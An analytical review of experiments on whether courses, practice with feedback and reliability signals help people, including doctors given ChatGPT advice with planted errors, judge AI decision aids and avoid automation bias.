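
None of these lessons taught people to read a heatmap, a SHAP chart or a confidence score. Some evidence suggests that such teaching is needed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, some people found written explanations of an AI's uncertainty hard to understand, and one described the AI as "very contradictory and confused". The experiment did not include a lesson that might have helped them.

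Knowing about AI in general may not be enough. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) is one of the few studies in this area to use professionals, human-resources managers looking at software that recommends job candidates. Two kinds of explanation, a summary of the model's criteria and a counterfactual (what would have to change for the recommendation to be different), either made no difference to how well managers understood the software or made their understanding worse, particularly among those with low or medium AI literacy. Managers with high AI literacy were confident but scored lower on objective understanding.

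A study of people using ChatGPT, described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, found a similar result. Users at every skill level overestimated their performance, and those with higher AI literacy overestimated it more. Both studies compared people who already differed in AI literacy, so they do not show that a course would cause overconfidence. Still, the results give course designers a reason to test people's understanding instead of asking people to rate it.

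*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) found that analogies and conversational explanations may make people believe they understand an AI better than they do, which can lead to overreliance. A teacher who explains a heatmap with a vivid comparison could have this effect on students.

The logic experiment by He and colleagues came closest to testing whether instruction helps people use an explanation. Half of the participants in each group, with or without the tutorial, saw highlights on the five phrases that received the most attention inside the model. The highlights did not significantly improve accuracy or either reliance rate, and worked no better for people who had taken the tutorial. Most people who saw them rated them only slightly or very slightly helpful. He and colleagues suspect that people struggled to connect the separate phrases into an argument. The tutorial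 could not have helped with this because it explained the logic questions, not the highlights.

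## Experiments on practice with feedback and exposure to errors

A lesson can teach people that a decision aid makes mistakes. If people work through cases and then learn the right answers, they can also find out which cases the aid gets wrong. The experiments on this kind of practice studied students, novices and people recruited online, not professionals doing their own work, but most of them did test training itself.

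### Meeting failures in a simulated control room

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, a decision aid usually raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid at any time by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and recent readings.

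The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students. For the other half, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

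Students who had experienced silent failures in training checked the readings more often when there was no alarm (19 clicks a minute, compared with 14). When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of them failed to notice it in time, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. At the second missed fault, the rates were 18% and 22%, so the students who had only been warned seem to have learned about as much from the first missed fault as the others had learned from training.

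The training did not help with wrong diagnoses. Students in both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% ordered the wrong repair for the last fault, with almost no difference between the groups. By contrast, in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often when the aid was silent.

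People seem to learn about the particular kind of failure they have seen. If this also holds for mammography, practice on false alarms would do little to make radiologists search for cancers the software missed, so a course would need to include both kinds of error.

More checking does not always stop people from following wrong advice. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to detect the error. On earlier faults, though, those who followed it had checked 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% among those who caught it.

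Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, examined this more closely with 88 engineering students and a newer version of the simulation. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session, so they experienced the error on the job rather than in training. At the end of the session, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, and 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early error followed that diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

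| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed it, no early failure | Followed it, early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the shorter sessions. The sample is too small to show that the effect wears off, but that would be a concern for hospitals whose software is usually right. In the longer sessions, students who had not met an early failure still checked 92.0% of the relevant readings, which left little room for improvement. Those who had met one checked 97.4%. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, and four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in.

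Both experiments measured how often students followed wrong advice but did not measure how often they rejected correct advice. This omission matters less in the simulation than it would in a clinic, because a student who doubts a correct diagnosis can confirm it by checking the readings. A radiologist who doubts a correct flag may have only the same ambiguous image to recheck, and so is more likely to reject the flag.

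The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, even in experts. These experiments are compatible with that view. Practice with an aid that never fails gives people no reason to check it, and some students who had seen the aid fail still followed wrong advice. Training may still make such errors less common, even if it cannot prevent them entirely.

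### Letting people work out the AI's weaknesses

Few professionals have time to check every AI output thoroughly, so it would help them to know which ones need checking. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used an algorithm to pick practice cases that would show people where an AI was strong and weak. They recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

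One group of 50 participants practised on nine questions. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples that marked the limits of the topic. They then wrote down a lesson, ideally something like "the AI is bad at politics". In the test, they could reread their lessons when deciding whether to answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it.

The people who had practised scored 58.2 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and a group without practice scored 57.6. However, the practice group was at a disadvantage because only the other group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Practice seems to have helped people recognise which questions they should answer themselves. They scored 67.6 on those questions, compared with 57.6 for the group without practice. When they let the AI answer, they scored lower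 than the other group (50.7 against 57.8).

Only 25 of the 50 people who practised this way wrote accurate lessons. Those 25 scored 62.8, and the other 25 scored 53.5. This does not show that the lessons caused the difference, because careful people may both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly. Even those who wrote accurate lessons often failed to follow them.

Half of the group missed a pattern as simple as "always wrong on this topic", which is discouraging because real software rarely has such clear-cut weaknesses. In their next method, the researchers therefore told people the pattern instead of leaving them to find it.

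### Teaching people the pattern

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated most of the work of writing such a course. They tested it on blurred photographs taken from cars, in which people had to say whether there was a traffic light. The method has four steps:

1. **Record what people do.** Twenty-five people judged photographs without the AI and then with it. For each photograph, the researchers recorded whether the person and the AI were right, and whether people used the AI's answer.
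2. **Find groups of cases.** Software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs have similar numbers. It then searches for groups of similar photographs on which people would do better if they changed their habits.
3. **Describe each group.** A language model reads captions of 15 photographs from the group and five from outside it, and writes a description. The software looks for a photograph outside the group that fits the description and one inside that does not, and the language model uses these to improve the description.
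4. **Teach the rule.** The learner judges a photograph from the group and finds out whether they and the AI were right. The screen then shows whether to use or ignore the AI on such photographs, how accurate people and the AI are on them, and more examples. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

In the second step, the software looks for rules with a large gain:

Gain = errors people make with their present habits − errors they would make if they followed the rule

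Suppose a group contains 100 photographs of highways at night. People make 30 errors on them because they often accept the AI's answer, and would make 18 if they ignored it, so the rule "ignore the AI" has a gain of 12 fewer errors. If people already ignored the AI on these photographs, the gain would be zero however bad the AI was, and the course could skip them. A plain list of the AI's weaknesses would include many that users already handle well.

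The software also rejects groups that are too small, too large or too mixed. In one setting, the same choice had to be right for at least 80% of the photographs in a group.

The third step matters because a loose description would make people apply the rule to the wrong cases. In one example, the group consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description left out that the roads were empty, because captions mentioned cars only when cars were present. After the software found a busy city street that seemed to fit the description, the language model added the missing detail. MIT News simplifies the rule to ignoring the AI when the photograph shows a highway at night.

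### A gain on traffic lights and none on a knowledge test

The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions from a broad knowledge test, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. About 50 people took part in each condition. Everyone, including those who got no practice, first read a card that gave the AI's average accuracy.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Knowledge test |
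|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no practice | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after full onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after practice without these rules | 80.4% | Not tested |
| Person with AI, rules on screen but no practice | 81.4% | 69.8% |

In the traffic-light task, onboarding raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. People also used the AI's answer more often, in 25.5% of cases rather than 16.5%. More frequent use alone cannot explain the gain, because people and the AI were about equally accurate, so using its answer more often at random would have left accuracy at about 79%.

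The learners must have become better at choosing when to use the AI, or better at spotting traffic lights themselves. The experiment cannot distinguish between these, because nobody judged photographs without the AI after the practice. *Tool and Trainer* (2025), a paper on learning cancer diagnosis with AI, argues that the two benefits reinforce each other, since someone who understands the task better can also judge the AI's predictions better. A hospital would welcome either benefit, but only better choices about when to use the AI would show that people had learned to use it.

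It is also unclear how much the rules contributed. Mozannar and colleagues point out that practice without the rules did not produce a significant gain, and conclude that the full method did more than make people familiar with the task. But the results with and without the rules differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance given the reported margins of error, so the evidence for the rules is weaker than the evidence for the full method.

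Onboarding had no effect on the knowledge test. Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons: GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and its explanations often contained signs of uncertainty, such as a statement that the question did not give enough information. People could use these signs to spot doubtful answers without any training. People using the AI without onboarding already did slightly better than the AI alone, so there was probably less left for onboarding to improve.

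Showing the rules during the test was not a reliable substitute for practice. On the traffic-light task, people who saw the rules without practising did nearly as well as those who got full onboarding. On the knowledge test, people who saw only the rules did worse than those who got neither rules nor practice, although that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. People who got both onboarding and the on-screen rules scored 79.9% on the traffic-light task, lower than those who got onboarding alone, and took longer over each photograph.

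### Debugging the AI's advice

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested training meant to make people more critical of both the AI's advice and its explanation. The 234 participants, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each review, they answered alone, then answered again after seeing the AI's advice with the ten most influential words highlighted. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it, and the AI was right on eight in each set.

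In between, most participants debugged the AI on eight other reviews. They corrected highlights that seemed wrong and said whether its advice was right, then got feedback on both. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. This is one of the few experiments in which people practised on the explanations themselves.

Reliance on the AI went down, which was the wrong direction, since it was far more accurate than the participants.

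| Measure | All who debugged, before | After | Those who saw the AI's errors first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Switch rate | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Hold rate | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The switch rate fell and the hold rate barely changed, so people followed good advice less often and were hardly better at rejecting bad advice. The switch rate fell most among those who saw the AI's errors at the start of the debugging.

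He and colleagues suspect that an early look at the AI's weaknesses gave people a bad first impression. But the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the control group, so the debugging may not have caused the decline. Participants took 51 minutes on average instead of the expected 30, and some may simply have been tired. They thought the AI was right on about six reviews out of ten both before and after.

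The design of the practice could still have done harm. The AI was wrong on four of the eight debugging reviews, compared with two in ten elsewhere. Someone who thought the practice was representative would conclude that the AI was right only half the time and could reasonably ignore it. The researchers also chose at random which practice reviews came with wrong advice, so there was no reason to expect a pattern in the errors.

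Course designers cannot avoid the first problem by using a realistic share of errors. If software is wrong in 5% of cases, 20 typical cases contain only one error on average, which is too few to learn from. Designers can instead include more errors and tell trainees how common errors really are. The card in the traffic-light experiment similarly stated the AI's average accuracy. Nobody has tested whether combining extra errors with the true error rate keeps trainees from rejecting good advice.

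### Critical use when there is no answer key

In all the experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answers, but a social worker who screens reports of child abuse rarely finds out what the right answer was. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) argue that in social work, criminal justice and health care, what a model predicts is often not quite what the professional has to decide.

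Suppose a tool estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years, and a worker has to decide whether somebody should visit the family now. A child may need a visit and never enter foster care, perhaps because the visit led to help. If researchers counted a decision to visit as wrong whenever the child stayed at home, they would penalise some good decisions.

Kawakami and colleagues therefore propose a different goal, critical use, which is the ability to weigh a prediction against knowledge that the model lacks. For example, the tool might give a family a high score because of five earlier reports, and the worker might learn from the caller that all five came from a neighbour in a dispute with the family. A worker who discounts the score for this reason is using the tool critically, while one who discounts it out of dislike for computers is not, even if both make the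 same decision.

Researchers tested training in a randomised online experiment on child-maltreatment screening. Novices got quick practice at making decisions with an AI's predictions, with no real child at risk. They came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they had learned when to rely on the predictions by using the written accounts of each case, which the AI did not have.

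This is encouraging because much of many professionals' work involves combining a score with information from outside the model. But learning to decide like experts helps only if the experts decide well. Suppose experienced workers override the AI in 30 of 100 cases. If 20 of those overrides are right, a novice who copies them corrects 20 errors and introduces 10. If only 12 are right, the novice corrects 12 errors and introduces 18, and would do better to follow the AI.

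Research on child protection decisions made without AI suggests that either could happen. *Improving the accuracy of social work judgements* (Wilkins, 2024) describes a sample of 4,000 American decisions on whether maltreatment had occurred, with an estimated accuracy of between about 74% and 87%. In a study of 129 similar decisions from New Jersey, only 42% were accurate. Experienced workers may also share prejudices about certain families, and a novice who learned to copy their disagreements with the AI would learn those prejudices too.

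Checking what happened to the children later does not fully show whether the novices made good decisions. Wilkins also describes a British study of 138 cases of children who returned home from foster care, 59% of whom were maltreated again within five years. The researchers took this as a sign of poor judgement, but some of the decisions may have been reasonable given what the workers knew. It would also help to ask independent reviewers who had not seen the AI's score whether the novices' reasons justified overriding it. The novices' resemblance to experts shows that practice changed how they used the tool, but it is weaker evidence that they made better decisions.

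### Where practice is most likely to work

Practice most clearly helped people who had some way to catch the AI's errors themselves. The engineering students could look at the readings, the people judging traffic lights were as accurate as the AI, and the child-welfare novices had information that the model lacked. By contrast, people judging hotel reviews had little information beyond the text and the AI's highlights, and those taking the knowledge test knew much less than the AI. As with lessons on machine learning, professionals might therefore gain more than most laypeople, but these experiments did not test that.

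The errors in practice also have to resemble the errors at work. Students who practised with silent failures learned to watch for them, and rules about night-time highways can help only if the AI keeps making mistakes on those roads. In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, people who let the AI answer did worse on the two topics they had not practised than on the nine they had, though the difference was not significant.

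### Whether practice survives an update

Lessons about when to trust an AI can mislead users after a software update. Suppose people classify 80 of 100 nighttime highway photographs correctly and the AI classifies 60, so a course teaches them to ignore the AI on such photographs. If an update raises the AI's score to 90, trained users who still ignore it will get 80 right, while untrained users who have come to trust it may do better. Updates can also create weaknesses that the course never covered.

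Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that users must update their understanding of an AI whenever it changes, but they kept the AI fixed. None of the experiments here trained people on one version of a model and tested them on the next. In the simulation by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who saw a single early failure regained trust only slowly over many correct diagnoses, and never trusted the system as much as students who had not seen it fail. Users might be just as slow to notice that an update had fixed an old weakness.

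Automated onboarding would make an outdated course easier to replace. After an update, the developers could run the new model on the old photographs and search for new rules, reusing their data on how people performed without the AI. They would still need new data on when people use the AI, because the first course was meant to change that. The habit of checking advice against independent evidence should remain more useful after an update than a rule about where one version fails, but it takes more of a professional's time.

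## Trials with doctors who had been trained

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan have run three randomised trials with doctors who had taken a course on using language models. The trials did not test the course itself, because every doctor had taken it and the researchers varied something else. Two other studies, one with doctors from 39 countries and one in Japan, also come close to testing training without quite doing so.

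| Participants | Training | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| 44 doctors, Pakistan | Everyone, 20 hours | Sound AI advice, or advice with planted errors |
| 60 doctors, Pakistan | Everyone, 20 hours | Access to a language model, or no access |
| 72 doctors, Pakistan | Everyone, at least 10 hours | AI advice with or without signals of its reliability |
| 326 doctors, 39 countries | Everyone, 1.5 hours | A test without AI before the course, and one with AI after it |
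| 20 doctors, Japan | None | AI advice with or without a prompt to judge it |

### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors took a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six written cases. For each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT, their usual sources, or both.

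Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got ChatGPT's six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should be able to identify them.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) sets out the scoring scheme, which gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the choice of the most likely diagnosis, and sensible next steps. Participating doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

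Errors can therefore still mislead doctors who have spent 20 hours learning about language models. But the trial cannot show what the course achieved, since untrained doctors might have scored 60% with the same flawed advice, or the same 73%. The 14-point drop also can't be usefully compared with the 11.3 points that untrained clinicians lost when shown biased models in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, because the tasks and the errors were too different.

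The average also understates the harm from flawed advice because it includes three cases where the advice was sound. If the planted errors did no harm in those cases, the difference in the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

However, automation bias may not account for all of that loss. The comparison group had good advice on the same cases, so the difference combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Suppose doctors would score 60% on a case by themselves, 85% with good advice and 57% with bad advice. The two groups would then differ by 28 points, even though bad advice lowered scores by only 3 points compared with no advice.

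The group's figures make this a serious possibility. In their trial of access to a language model, described below, access raised scores by 27.5 points. If sound advice helped as much here, doctors could have ignored every flawed recommendation and still scored about 28 points lower on those cases than doctors given sound advice. This comparison is rough because the two trials may have used cases of different difficulty. A third group without AI would have settled the question, as would comparing how often doctors who had and had not seen the planted wrong diagnosis gave it.

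In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection, that any wrong information has this effect. A misleading note from a colleague might lower a doctor's score just as much, and the trial had no comparison group that received one. Even if they are right, a hospital still has to worry about wrong advice from a chatbot. But if doctors tend to accept wrong suggestions from any source, a course might protect them better by building a habit of checking each suggestion against the patient's findings than by teaching them how language models work.

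### Access to a language model

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested whether access to a language model helped doctors who had already been trained to use one. The trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 60 trained doctors to diagnose up to six written cases, either with the model and conventional resources or with conventional resources alone. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. The two groups took about the same time per case.

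This large benefit came from access to the model. The doctors without the model had taken the same course, so the course alone cannot explain the difference between the groups. The course may have made the model more useful to the doctors who had it, but to test this, the trial would also have had to give the model to untrained doctors.

The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it. Yet according to LUMS, doctors outscored the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi said that these involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. Always copying the model would have raised the doctors' average score but lost these corrections. A course that taught doctors to recognise such cases could in principle have raised their scores above the model's.

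However, the gap may exaggerate how often doctors rejected good advice. The scoring scheme in the trial with planted errors rewarded lists of supporting and opposing findings, and the scheme in this trial covered the same elements. A language model can easily produce such lists, but a doctor with about twelve minutes per case may agree with the diagnosis and still leave out half of the findings.

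Some researchers have looked for the effect of training by comparing this trial with earlier ones. The usual comparison is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial of 50 US doctors who had not taken such a course. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their scores. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* contrasts that result with more recent work and suggests that doctors may benefit more when they are also trained in AI literacy.

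The figures for the US trial come from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. They are medians, while those for Pakistan are means.

| | Pakistan, trained doctors | US, untrained doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 42.6% | 74% |
| With the language model | 71.4% | 76% |
| Language model alone | About 83% | About 90% |

The most obvious problem with comparing the trials' gains is that the US doctors scored higher without a language model than the Pakistani doctors did with one, so they had much less room to improve. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the doctors' scores and the model's was closed. Access to the model closed 27.5 of 39 points in Pakistan, or about 70%, and 2 of 16 points in the US, or about 13%.

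That could still be an effect of training, but other explanations fit equally well. The Pakistani doctors scored low without the model, so they probably found these cases very hard, which would have given them more reason to accept help. They would also have done well by accepting nearly everything, so the high share does not show that they had learned to be selective. They also used a newer model, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, and had 75 minutes instead of 60.

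The answer also depends on which trial is used for the comparison. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence on access as limited and mixed, with early randomised trials disagreeing. When trials already disagree for other reasons, one good result among trained doctors is weak evidence that the training helped.

### Colour-coded signals of reliability

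Of the group's three trials, only the third tested an uncertainty display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, along with a number and a traffic light for the specific advice they were reading.

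The software set the traffic light by averaging three language models' ratings of their confidence in the recommendation, according to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT is right 85% of the time. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% average about 82%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% average 90%, so it is orange. Red means only that the average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so a doctor who takes it to mean "probably wrong" would be misreading it. The ratings may also be poorly calibrated. If language models tend to give almost everything a 95% rating, the light will seldom be red when it should be.

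Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the signals hinted at which particular recommendations to doubt, which a general course cannot do. Puppart and Aru's text for high-school students gave no such hints, and it made the students ignore more of the correct advice.

The overall score, however, combines cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice. A gain of 7.6 points across all six cases could be a gain of about 15 points on the three with flawed advice and no change on the others, or a gain of 20 points on the flawed ones and a loss of about 5 on the sound ones. If it were the second, some of the improvement would come from general scepticism, and the signals could do harm in a clinic where the advice is nearly always right.

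It probably also helped that the researchers inserted the errors into the text. A language model that can produce the right diagnosis can often detect a wrong one written by somebody else. The other models are more likely to make the same mistake when the error is ChatGPT's own, and GPT-5.1 would be rating its own reasoning. If all three models made the same mistake, their average confidence would be high and the light would be orange or green. The trial therefore shows that doctors can use an informative warning, but the same software might give much weaker warnings in ordinary practice.

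Every doctor had at least 10 hours of training, so the trial also does not show whether doctors need a course before they can use the signals. Doctors may understand a red light without training. Part of the course had little relevance to the trial, since participants read recommendations prepared in advance and did not write prompts.

### Test scores before and after a course

A larger study, *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026), tested 326 general practitioners and internists, 94.5% of whom had no previous training in AI. The doctors answered multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, treatment and patient counselling, watched a 1.5-hour online course, and then took a second test.

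The course covered uses of AI in diagnosis, treatment and triage, along with privacy and ethics. It also included instructions to evaluate the AI's answers and the reasons behind them before accepting them. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share of doctors who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%.

But the doctors could use ChatGPT only in the second test. The researchers chose it because earlier studies showed that GPT models did especially well on medical exam questions, so access to it would probably have raised scores a good deal even without the course. If untrained doctors with ChatGPT had scored 75%, for instance, the course would account for less than 3 of the 21 points.

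The results by specialty also suggest that much of the improvement came from ChatGPT itself rather than the training. General practitioners started about 12 points behind internists and gained 10 points more, so most of the gap closed. The gap would be expected to narrow like this if doctors in both groups were largely adopting the same answers from ChatGPT. There is no obvious reason why a lesson in judging AI output would help general practitioners so much more, though they may have had more to learn.

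The researchers used two sets of questions. Each doctor took one set before the course and the other after it, with about half starting on each, so easier questions in the second test cannot explain the improvement. The improvement could still have come from the course, the software or both.

Qunaibi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They considered adding a group that used AI without the course, but thought that too few doctors would complete two long tests without the course as a reward. A simple solution would be to have half of the doctors take the second test with ChatGPT before the course, and the other half after it. Every doctor would still get the course, and the difference between the halves on that test would show the effect of the training.

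Dropout is another reason for caution, since only 326 of 1,665 eligible doctors finished. Qunaibi and colleagues argue that their volunteers were already keen on AI, so the study may underestimate what training could do for other doctors. But the test scores could easily overestimate the benefit, because doctors who got little out of the course or struggled with ChatGPT had less reason to finish.

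After the course, doctors also had more confidence in AI's accuracy and were more willing to use it with patients. The study did not measure whether they had previously been rejecting sound AI advice or accepting too much, so it is unclear whether these changes were an improvement.

### Asking doctors to judge the advice

Training takes time, and a hospital might hope to get some of the same benefit by reminding doctors to think about the software's advice. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested such a reminder on 20 doctors in Japan. The reminder gave them no information about the software.

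The doctors read 20 case histories based on real patients. Each came from software that questions patients in the waiting room, summarises their answers and lists ten possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Doctors had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own. Ten of the doctors, chosen at random, also had to say for each case whether they thought the list included the correct diagnosis.

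The ten doctors given the prompt named the correct diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, and the others did so in 46%. The difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 4 percentage points with the prompt to a loss of about 13, so a large benefit is unlikely even though the trial was small.

The doctors' answers to the prompt help to explain why it failed.

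| | Doctor said the diagnosis was on the list | Doctor said it was not |
|---|---|---|
| It was on the list | 87 | 13 |
| It was not on the list | 64 | 36 |

The doctors judged the list correct in about three quarters of all cases, although it was correct in only half. Their ability to tell correct lists from incorrect ones was modest but better than chance, with a d′ of about 0.77. With the same ability and no bias toward saying yes, they would have judged about 65% of the lists correctly instead of 61.5%. A warning against trusting the software too much would therefore have helped less than a better way to tell a good list from a bad one.

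Doctors found the diagnosis in 54.5% of cases when they judged the list correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Recognising the diagnosis may have helped them judge the list, rather than the reverse, because a doctor who has recognised appendicitis can simply look for it on the list. Better medical knowledge would then improve both skills, and teaching doctors to judge AI advice might improve neither.

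The prompt may even have raised doctors' confidence in the software. Doctors who had judged the list case by case later estimated its accuracy at 72.5%, while the others estimated 45%, which was closer to the truth. With ten doctors in each group, this difference could be due to chance. But the doctors who judged each case had said yes in three quarters of them, and may have matched their overall estimate to those answers.

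Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that doctors need some objective indicator. They contrast their prompt with an earlier drone simulation in which the system warned people when they were trusting it too much, and performance improved. The later trial in Pakistan fits this view, since its traffic lights gave doctors a clue about each recommendation and their scores went up.

### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned professionals to take or not take a course on an AI tool, and then measured how often they followed the tool's correct and incorrect advice. The closest experiments each lack some part of this design.

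The cancer diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer* varied the training and measured responses to both correct and wrong AI advice, but its participants were novices. Some learned the task with AI help and others without it. In the later test, those who had learned with AI went against its correct advice in 15.5% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the others. Both groups went against its wrong advice equally often, in about two thirds of cases.

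Learners who had trained with AI seemed better at telling right advice from wrong, because they followed more right advice without following more wrong advice. They also rejected wrong advice more often when the researchers counted the AI as calling a case malignant only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. All the novices had some training, so the experiment shows that one way of learning was better than another. It is weaker evidence about doctors, who already know how to diagnose cancer and would mainly need to learn about the AI.

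Aviation researchers did vary training directly, though with conventional automation rather than AI. They distinguish omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the automation gave no warning, from commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the automation. Both can be common. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight simulation in which students followed an average of 3.9 out of 6 wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

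Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Bahner and colleagues found almost the reverse with engineering students. Experiencing silent failures made the students better at noticing missed faults but not at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Explaining the bias may be enough to make people question an instruction on the screen, while noticing that a warning is absent requires a habit of looking. In related experiments with professional pilots, automation bias persisted among crews even when they were explicitly trained to verify what the automation did.

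A trial with four groups would answer the question for AI tools. Researchers would randomly assign professionals to take a course or not, then give half of each group sound advice and the other half advice with planted errors. The table gives invented scores for two possible courses. The column for flawed advice counts only the cases with errors.

| Professionals | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Gap |
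|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 85% | 57% | 28 points |
| Course that improves discrimination | 85% | 67% | 18 points |
| Course that produces general scepticism | 75% | 67% | 8 points |

Both courses raise scores on flawed advice by 10 points, but the sceptical course also lowers scores on sound advice by 10 points. It therefore has no net benefit even where errors are common, and it does harm where they are rare. The trial with 44 doctors measured automation bias by the gap between scores on sound and flawed advice. That gap is smallest for the sceptical course, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would choose the wrong course.

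Professionals who don't take the course should spend the same time learning something unrelated, so that extra attention or enthusiasm cannot explain the result. Two more groups, one trained and one untrained, could work without AI. Including them would show whether the course made people better at the task itself, and whether people did worse with bad advice than with none.

The trial should also record each professional's answer before the advice appears, so that researchers can calculate the switch rate and the hold rate. This is practical with doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 answers that physicians gave before and after seeing a language model's advice. The physicians' switch rate was 64.3% and their hold rate was 64.6%.

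That study found something a course could teach, although it did not compare trained with untrained physicians. The switch rate was 34% without a supporting citation and 77% with one. The hold rate was 92% without one and 35% with one, and discrimination (d′) was about 1.0 and 0.35. The questions with citations may have differed from those without, so the citations may not have caused all of these differences. Still, physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to stop checking, and a four-group trial could test whether a lesson about citations changes that.

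Such a trial would have to be much larger than those in Pakistan, because only cases in which the professional starts out right and the AI is wrong count towards the hold rate. In the citation study, the 95% confidence interval for that rate ran from 51% to 78%, even with 736 answers. Planting errors in the AI's advice makes such cases more common. If half of the advice is wrong and doctors are right on their own half of the time, a quarter of their answers will count.

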